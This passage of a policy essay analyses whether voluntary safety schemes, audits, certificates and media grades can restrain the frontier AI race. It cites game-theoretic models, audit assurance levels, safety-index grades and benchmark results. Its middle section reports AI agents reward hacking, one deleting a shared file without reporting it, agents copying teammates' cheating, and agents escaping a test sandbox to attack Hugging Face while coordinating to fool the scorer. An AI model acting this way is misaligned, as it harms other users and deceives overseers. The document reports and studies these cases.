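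Penalties could be much higher than in the state schemes. A developer that broke the verification rules would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. For one violation lasting a year, that would be at most $365 million, or about 11 per cent of the average yearly AI spending of the smallest developer covered. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

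A suspension comes closest to the punishment that Han and colleagues had in mind, because it takes away time, which a rich developer in a race may value more than money. But only an imminent catastrophic risk triggers a suspension, so a developer that violated its own safety policy without creating such a risk would face only the fine.

Fathom praised the bill for also holding verifiers to account, by letting the government revoke an IVO's licence if its work proves unreliable. This resembles a vigilant incentive, since the IVO keeps earning fees until the government discovers a serious failure. It has the same weakness, because an IVO has little to fear if nobody else can find what it missed.

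OpenAI has endorsed the Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer could have a commercial reason to support audits even if they are costly. In an assurance game, a developer will take care if it is confident that its rivals will too, and a rule that binds them gives it that confidence.

None of this was federal law by 4 December 2026. Three Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the July bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised it, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision keeps the IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's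 MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

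## The view that the race overwhelms voluntary schemes

Sceptics think a developer that slows down for safety mostly loses ground to its rivals, so only a rule that binds every developer will help. Many people inside the companies now say something similar. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who do not think they can safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

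### More rivals, less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, so e measures how much it minds losing.

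Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε/n that it wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five.

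Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. If the two teams in the first example know their own capabilities, or each other's, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team takes more chances when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. A certificate that shows only how careful a developer is wouldn't have this effect, but published test results might if they also show how capable its models are.

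In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

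They also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to go slower, because its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This supports the case for voluntary schemes, but the rivals have to believe the commitment, and a policy that the firm can rewrite next year is not very convincing. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules because these rules relieve the pressure to keep up. So when AI companies ask for regulation, they may be acting in their own interest and still be right that they can't slow down alone.

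### The prize and the shared hazard

Gan quantifies the sceptics' argument. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, improving capabilities and researching safety, with safety's share fixed at 5 per cent. Each developer chooses only how much compute to devote to capability research, which determines how fast it progresses.

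A catastrophe can come from using a dangerous model or from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A slower developer therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, although it also spends longer at that level. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the risk from the longer exposure.

A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its ordinary business and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

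To see why developers race, Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay has to make the industry before they will accept it. The model adds up the hazard over the whole period as H, so that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. An extra month is worth accepting if it reduces H by at least

- r, under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone
- Nr + κ(N − 1)π, when N developers race.

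Under a common rule, no developer loses its place, so the only loss from delay is that profits arrive later, which Gan puts at r = 0.25 per cent a month. A racing developer counts only its own third of the hazard, so the same loss looks three times as large, at 0.75 per cent. Delay also lowers its odds of winning. The effect of a month's head start on those odds, κ, is 7.5 per cent, and the prize's share of everything at stake, π, is one half, which adds another 7.5 per cent. A racing developer therefore turns down any delay that reduces H by less than about 0.083 a month, a threshold 33 times as high as under a common rule.

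| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The developers still finish in 69 months when they spend only 0.06 per cent of their compute on research, because their compute doubles every six months and is almost 3,000 times as large by the end. Gan assumes that this growth continues however slowly the models improve, but investors might stop funding it if progress is slow. A delay of more than four years would also be hard to maintain, and if the delay is limited to 12 months, even the best common rule leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

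### What one developer can achieve alone

If one developer slows to 0.06 per cent on its own, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, because they have a little less to gain by hurrying once a competitor is out of contention. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. By Gan's formulas, the careful developer finishes about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent.

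The same formulas show why a voluntary pledge to go slowly wouldn't hold. Suppose that each developer's ordinary business is worth 10, that the prize is worth 30, and that each developer either races at 50 per cent or slows to 0.06. After allowing for catastrophe and for later profits being worth less, each can expect roughly:

| Developers racing | Value to each that races | Value to each that goes slowly |
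|---|---|---|
| Three | 5 | |
| Two | 9 | 3 |
| One | 22 | 5 |
| None | | 16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players, in which all three would get about three times as much if nobody raced.

A developer can gain by cheating without racing at full speed. If the other two keep to the slow pace, a developer that puts 5 per cent of its compute into research has an expected payoff of about 27. It is almost as likely to win the prize as it would be at 50 per cent, and much less likely to destroy it. For reputation to deter this, outsiders would have to notice how the developer was using that 5 per cent, and the loss of reputation would have to reduce its expected payoff by about two fifths.

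### More safety work at the same speed

Most voluntary schemes call for developers to take more precautions, not to slow down. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that these work in the long term.

Gan tests the effect of more safety work by making every developer use 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent, partly because of diminishing returns. In this model, half of what developers learn about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute they use for it. Five times as much compute therefore produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The developers also speed up. If they kept to their old speed, the risk would be about 46 per cent under Gan's equations.

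Speed is less dangerous once developers know more about safety, so they raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. This leaves nothing for customers, and the risk goes back up to 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4 per cent.

A 21-point drop would still be a remarkable achievement for a safety scheme. Gan argues that most of the danger remains because the developers still have little time to learn.

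Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer would gain as much as before by moving faster, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Its audits could reduce the risk only by increasing safety work or making it more productive. Making the same promises legally binding would still let each developer choose its own speed, so the objection applies equally to some kinds of regulation. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

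Of the changes Gan considers, only a common rule or the immediate publication of all capability findings would slow developers to the coordinated pace. With immediate publication, no developer could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they released. Gan's result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable their rivals are but don't gain those capabilities.

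### How much depends on the inputs

These numbers are illustrative. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers its figures "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and then sets the strength of competition for the prize so that they choose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong that competition would have to be to make developers race this hard, but it can't show that this is what makes real developers race.

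Gan also tries to separate the effect of the contest from the effect of the shared hazard. The two reinforce each other, so the estimated size of each depends on which one Gan removes first. Ending the contest first reduces the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If developers first take account of all the danger their own research creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and ending the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap.

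The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous to begin with:

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap closed by ending the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by ending it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At 25 per cent, then, the shared hazard explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. Charging developers for the danger they create would therefore become relatively more useful, and shrinking the prize less useful. Below a risk of about 12 per cent, the contest explains none of the gap, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would lead developers to spend more than half their compute on research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent, although a full-speed race should be more dangerous than the futures those researchers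 imagined.

The model leaves out several things that matter for voluntary schemes. Safety effort is fixed, so developers can't compete on safety or do more of it because an auditor is watching. Each developer chooses one research share for the whole period and, unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, can't respond when a rival speeds up. The model also doesn't count harm to the public, even under the common rule, which maximises only the developers' joint profits. Gan doesn't measure the quality of audits or the value of reputation.

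The last omission limits how far the verdict on the accord extends. Optimists expect audits to affect what a developer earns, but developers in Gan's model earn the same whatever an auditor finds. Gan doesn't model a reckless winner losing part of the prize, but does calculate what happens if a head start has half as much effect on the odds of winning. Developers then spend 8 per cent of their compute on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 per cent. That is a bigger improvement than spending five times as much on safety produces, and it doesn't require a speed limit. But for reputation to have this effect, it would have to be strong enough to change who wins the largest prize in the industry.

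## Whether outsiders can tell a careful developer from a careless one

Customers, recruits and governments can reward careful developers only if they can recognise them. Otherwise they face the lemons problem, which Akerlof described in 1970 with the example of bad used cars, or "lemons". Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer a price that suits an average car, so owners of good cars keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, and the price falls again.

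AI developers can also choose how good their product will be. Suppose a bank would pay $10 million for a model from a developer it knew to be careful and $6 million for one from a developer it knew to be careless, and that taking care costs a developer $2 million. If one developer takes care and the other doesn't, but the bank can't tell which is which, it offers each of them $8 million. The careful developer could then save $2 million by not taking care. Once the bank realises that neither developer is taking care, it pays only $6 million for a model. If both had taken care and could have proved it, each would have had $8 million left after paying for that care.

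Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that frontier AI is prone to this problem, because responsible developers bear the cost of safety while less cautious ones can make similar claims while spending less.

An outside check solves the problem only if careless developers fail it much more often than careful ones. In the bank example, a pass is worth at most $4 million more than a fail, so a developer will spend $2 million on care only if this raises its chance of passing by at least 50 percentage points. If nine in ten careful developers pass, the check can motivate care only if no more than four in ten careless ones pass. A check that everybody passes gives developers no reason to take care, even if its requirements look demanding.

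### Certificates for companies and for agents

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. According to the certification company TÜV NORD, a company has to set objectives, introduce controls, monitor its performance, audit itself and keep improving. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) lists seven areas an applicant must cover, from leadership and planning to performance evaluation.

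The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that the company has a working procedure for applying them. Two developers can therefore both pass the audit even if one accepts much more risk than the other.

The think tank CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of the certificate. A certificate may cover only part of a company. IBM's covers the management system behind its Granite models, according to Gauthier and Leist. Microsoft's covers its Security Copilot and a catalogue of models that includes some of OpenAI's, according to Enterprise AI World.

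A buyer still learns something from such a certificate, since a company with no procedure for handling AI risks would presumably fail to get one. CEPA thinks nervous corporate customers value evidence of an outside review. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's cloud business all have the certificate, so it can't help a customer choose between them.

AIUC-1 is a standard from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering customers or editing files. It combines a review of policies with tests of the agent, and AIUC links it to insurance. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom are from AIUC, think insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. As an example, they cite an underwriting standard that AIUC has proposed.

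An agent's safety depends partly on the filters and permissions around the model, so testing a finished agent is more informative for its buyer than checking a management system, but reveals less about the company that built the model. A customer-service agent might pass because its seller has blocked every dangerous tool, even if the model's developer did little testing before release. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

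### Tests of how models behave

Outsiders can also test models directly. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

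Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
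|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be sampling error, and it should matter to a company about to give an agent control of its files. Smaller differences are less reliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and Gemini 4 Neon's score also has a margin of error, so Neon may not cheat more often than Opus.

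These scores are also for individual models, which makes it hard to judge a developer by them. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The ranking also changes with the danger being tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A developer might have worked hard on one problem and neglected another.

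The results show that outsiders can learn little about this kind of conduct from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's cloud business all hold one, yet models from these three companies include both the best and the worst in the table.

Evaluators can count only the cheating they recognise. The US standards agency, NIST, used an automated tool to search records of earlier tests for cheating, and people then confirmed each case it reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed other cases and that its figures are not an absolute claim about any model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor for a similar study and calls its results lower bounds. If evaluators miss some models' cheating more often than others', perhaps because it is subtler, they could also be wrong about which models cheat most.

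A model's behaviour also depends on its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, using more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A low rate of cheating among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave in a large team.

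Something like this happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

Even a perfect test of a released model would leave out much of what a careful developer does. Outsiders have to look inside the company to learn whether it protects the model from theft, what it does with models it hasn't released, and whether its managers ever delay a launch because of a bad result.

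### Audits from inside the company

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by independent auditors with secure access to information that developers don't publish. The auditors would check whether a developer's safety claims are true and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

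Some think auditors should judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead about the whole. A developer may run its public model safely while its staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. A small change, such as giving a model access to a new tool, can make earlier tests irrelevant. Thieves who copy a model can run it without the safeguards an auditor approved.

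The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, so that people reading an audit know how much confidence it deserves. The access at each level adds to that at the levels below:

| Level | Time | What the auditors can examine | What they could establish | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
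| 2: moderate | Months | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, decision records, and staff from several teams | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; whether the developer followed its rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Every model in full, all training data, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the hardware supply chain |
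| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, short-notice inspections, and several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company that spends billions on AI can afford that, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, although they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

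A level 2 audit comes closest to showing whether a developer is careful. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the developer tells them, so a careless developer with tidy paperwork may pass. At level 2, they repeat some of the developer's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and ask staff how decisions are really made. Faking all this would take much more effort than writing a good policy, so passing would be stronger evidence that the developer is careful.

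Level-2 auditors, however, assume that nobody is deceiving them, and this assumption becomes less safe as more depends on the result. If a good audit merely helps a developer win a few contracts, it may not be worth corrupting records and coaching staff to get one. If the audit determines who may sell to governments, or who keeps a large share of the prize in the AI race, deception could be well worth it. A scheme with rewards large enough to change developers' behaviour may therefore need level-3 auditors, which were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

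In Gan's model, a developer could profitably break a promise to slow down by using just 5 per cent of its computing power. Level-2 auditors would see records of how the company allocates its computing power, but they couldn't rule out a training run missing from those records.

Actual practice was well short of level 2 at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has and made one-off assessments, usually under confidential contracts. Even so, government institutes in the United States and Britain tested some models before release and identified safety problems that the developers then fixed. The evaluation group METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level-1 audits.

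Some developers have since given outsiders more access. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did. The visit shows that a leading developer can admit independent investigators and let them publish. But they studied one incident that was already public, and a careless developer with no public accident may never receive such a visit.

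In September 2026 Amodei proposed a permanent version of this arrangement. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that outside evaluators at Anthropic would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such decisions would be political and commercial, not technical.

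The auditors can judge deletions that readers can't see. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A statement like this lets a company protect its secrets without leaving readers to guess whether it has hidden bad news.

If a developer withholds something from auditors without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors already do. Customers could apply the same rule to a company that refuses an audit altogether. In Akerlof's market, owners of good cars would gladly pay for an inspection, so buyers could reasonably suspect any car that came without one. This works only once audits are common and affordable, because the lack of a thorough audit reveals very little while few developers have had one.

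### Fast-moving models and scarce auditors

Krywko found that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves, and models change faster than standards bodies usually work. To keep up, Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors might review its management and safety culture once or twice a year, return after a major training run, release or accident, and use automatic monitoring for what changes daily. They would list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

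This would stop people relying on old results, but it wouldn't settle how safe a developer has to be. Where the law and industry practice are vague, auditors have to rely heavily on the developer's own safety framework. A developer that promises little could then get a better report than one that promises a lot and falls slightly short. Customers would have to compare the promises as well as the audits.

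Qualified auditors are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from other organisations, for example in biology or computer security, and that the field set up a system for accrediting auditors. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends agreed professional skills, public registers of members, and disciplinary procedures that can remove members from the register. Customers face a lemons problem with auditors too, and these measures would help them recognise competent ones. The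 measures would do less to increase the number of experts, at least at first, because many of the people who understand frontier models best already work for the companies that build them. Separately, auditors may not stay strict when those companies also pay them.

Developers are likely to optimize for any measure that brings in business. A developer that loses sales because of a published cheating rate may make its models more honest, or it may train them on tasks that closely resemble the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, run tests where the developer can't watch, and look for unexpected failures instead of working through a fixed list. But keeping tests secret makes it harder for outsiders to check that they measure what they should.

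Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so auditors want to examine the models' inner workings and sample their ordinary use as well. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research nonprofit Transluce, told Krywko that random sampling doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems.

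## Whether customers, investors and staff reward safety

Information about a developer affects its conduct only if people act on it by buying, investing or working somewhere else. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) model a simple case in which users read reports about AI products before deciding whether to adopt them.

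### When users check before they buy

In the model, a developer earns b whenever a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it c. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose from adopting an unsafe one. They can adopt everything, refuse everything, follow a free media outlet that guesses at random, or pay for a better outlet that correctly identifies whether a product is safe with probability q.

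If every user follows the better outlet, a careful developer wins a fraction q of them and earns qb − c. A careless developer sells only when the outlet makes a mistake, so it earns (1 − q)b. Taking care therefore pays if

(2q − 1)b > c.

With b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, a careful developer gets 0.26 per user and a careless one gets 0.04 if reports are right 90 per cent of the time. If reports are right only 60 per cent of the time, the careless developer does slightly better, getting 0.16 while the careful one gets 0.14. The two do equally well at 62.5 per cent, so reports can be quite inaccurate and still reward safety when it costs little. If safety costs 0.3, reports have to be right 87.5 per cent of the time.

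The reports can still work if some users ignore them. Those users treat safe and unsafe products alike, so they add the same amount to both developers' sales. If a fraction g of users follow the reports, the condition becomes g(2q − 1)b > c. At 90 per cent accuracy and the lower cost of safety, it is enough for 31 per cent of users to follow them.

However, users may have no reason to keep paying for reports. Suppose a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user, an unsafe one is worth −0.8, and a report costs 0.05. Under the model's payoffs, following reports that are 90 per cent accurate is a user's best choice only when between about 30 and 88 per cent of developers are careful. Above 88 per cent, a user does better to adopt everything, because the reports seldom prevent a bad purchase and sometimes warn against a good one. Once fewer than 31 per cent of users are checking, developers again gain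 more by being careless. Unsafe products then spread until reports are worth buying. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found cycles of this kind in their simulations.

When fewer than 30 per cent of developers are careful, users are better off refusing all AI products, which leaves nobody to reward a developer that improves. Of the runs from about 1.2 million starting points, 38.6 per cent ended with every developer careless and no users. Smaller simulated populations, in which users and developers sometimes tried a new strategy at random, could escape this state.

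Someone also has to produce good reports, and *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) treats commentators as self-interested too. In its model, a commentator gains from investigating a developer only if the chance of being wrong without investigating, multiplied by the difference in reputation between being right and being wrong, exceeds the cost of investigating. A commentator without an audience has no reputation to gain, and so no reason to investigate.

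Publicity has changed some developers' conduct. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recall that Google adjusted its AI search summaries in 2024 after one suggested adding glue to pizza, and that OpenAI removed contract terms that stopped former employees from criticising it after the news site Vox exposed those terms. Both changes were small sacrifices compared with delaying a major model.

### What grades did for restaurants

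In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants before and after the change, and cities in the county that made the cards compulsory with those that left them voluntary. Revenue rose by an estimated 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent relative to other parts of California, which suggests that kitchens became cleaner.

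Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital records and added data on illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen without grading. Using the same test, they found the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

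This re-analysis seriously weakens the grade cards as evidence that disclosure makes products safer. Customers may still have rewarded restaurants for better grades even if the food didn't become much safer. Grades can improve without safer food if restaurants learn to satisfy inspectors or inspectors become more generous.

Restaurants are also a favourable case for rewarding safety, because the grade is on display when customers choose, another restaurant is usually nearby, and the diner is the person who gets ill. Even so, the estimated changes in revenue for an A and a C differed by less than seven percentage points. In the race game, a player facing a careful rival did better by being careful only if winning carelessly would lose it at least about a sixth of the prize.

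### Grades for AI developers

The closest equivalent for AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. In July, the index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, using absolute standards, and decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them for each area, and then averaged the areas.

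| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | D− | F |
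| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta improved, while four got worse. Small changes in grade may mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between editions.

These grades partly measure how much companies disclose. The institute relies on those disclosures, cannot verify them, and admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft. Mistral, a French company that lets customers download and modify its models, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the approach penalises open models. Axios also notes that several reviewers are well known for their worries about advanced AI. A buyer who doesn't share those worries could reasonably give the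 overall grade little weight.

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey of AI companies was already influencing their internal discussions, and he took it as a good sign that more than half had answered. But answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators used to grade the companies, so it is an easy way to earn a better grade. xAI had answered before but did not this time.

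The most likely case of a company responding to criticism concerns whistleblowing policies, which set out how employees can report wrongdoing. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised the companies because only OpenAI had published its full policy, and only after the press had revealed its restrictive contracts. Anthropic then told the institute that it planned to publish more, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In December, Anthropic released a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

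The Index may have contributed to this, but it wasn't the only pressure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who want to report risks, had been campaigning since July for developers to publish their policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without a scandal or pressure from regulators. However, in September California had passed SB 53, which expanded protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Anthropic had supported the law, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes, so it may have been inclined to publish anyway. Four of the six major developers that AIWI tracked still had not published their policies, and one, which AIWI didn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

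But the companies backed away from more expensive commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. They still took the top four places in its ranking. A customer who simply picks the highest-ranked company puts no pressure on the leaders if they all weaken their pledges together.

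### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Customers have a direct reason to care about a chatbot that leaks their conversations or gives them bad medical advice. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues restrict their model to harms of this kind.

A small change to their payoffs shows how much weaker the incentive is when the harm falls on strangers. Suppose a product is worth 0.4 to its user whether or not the developer took care to prevent a catastrophe. A self-interested user then gains nothing from reports on the developer's safety, so won't buy them and adopts every product. The careless developer earns 0.4 per user and the careful one 0.3. Taking care would be more profitable only if at least 31 per cent of users bought reports for the sake of other people and turned down products that suited them when the reports were bad.

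The grades fit this explanation, since seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. But the difference could also arise because preventing a future AI system from escaping human control is harder than making today's chatbot refuse a dangerous request. A panel that thinks nobody has solved the harder problem will give everyone low marks on it.

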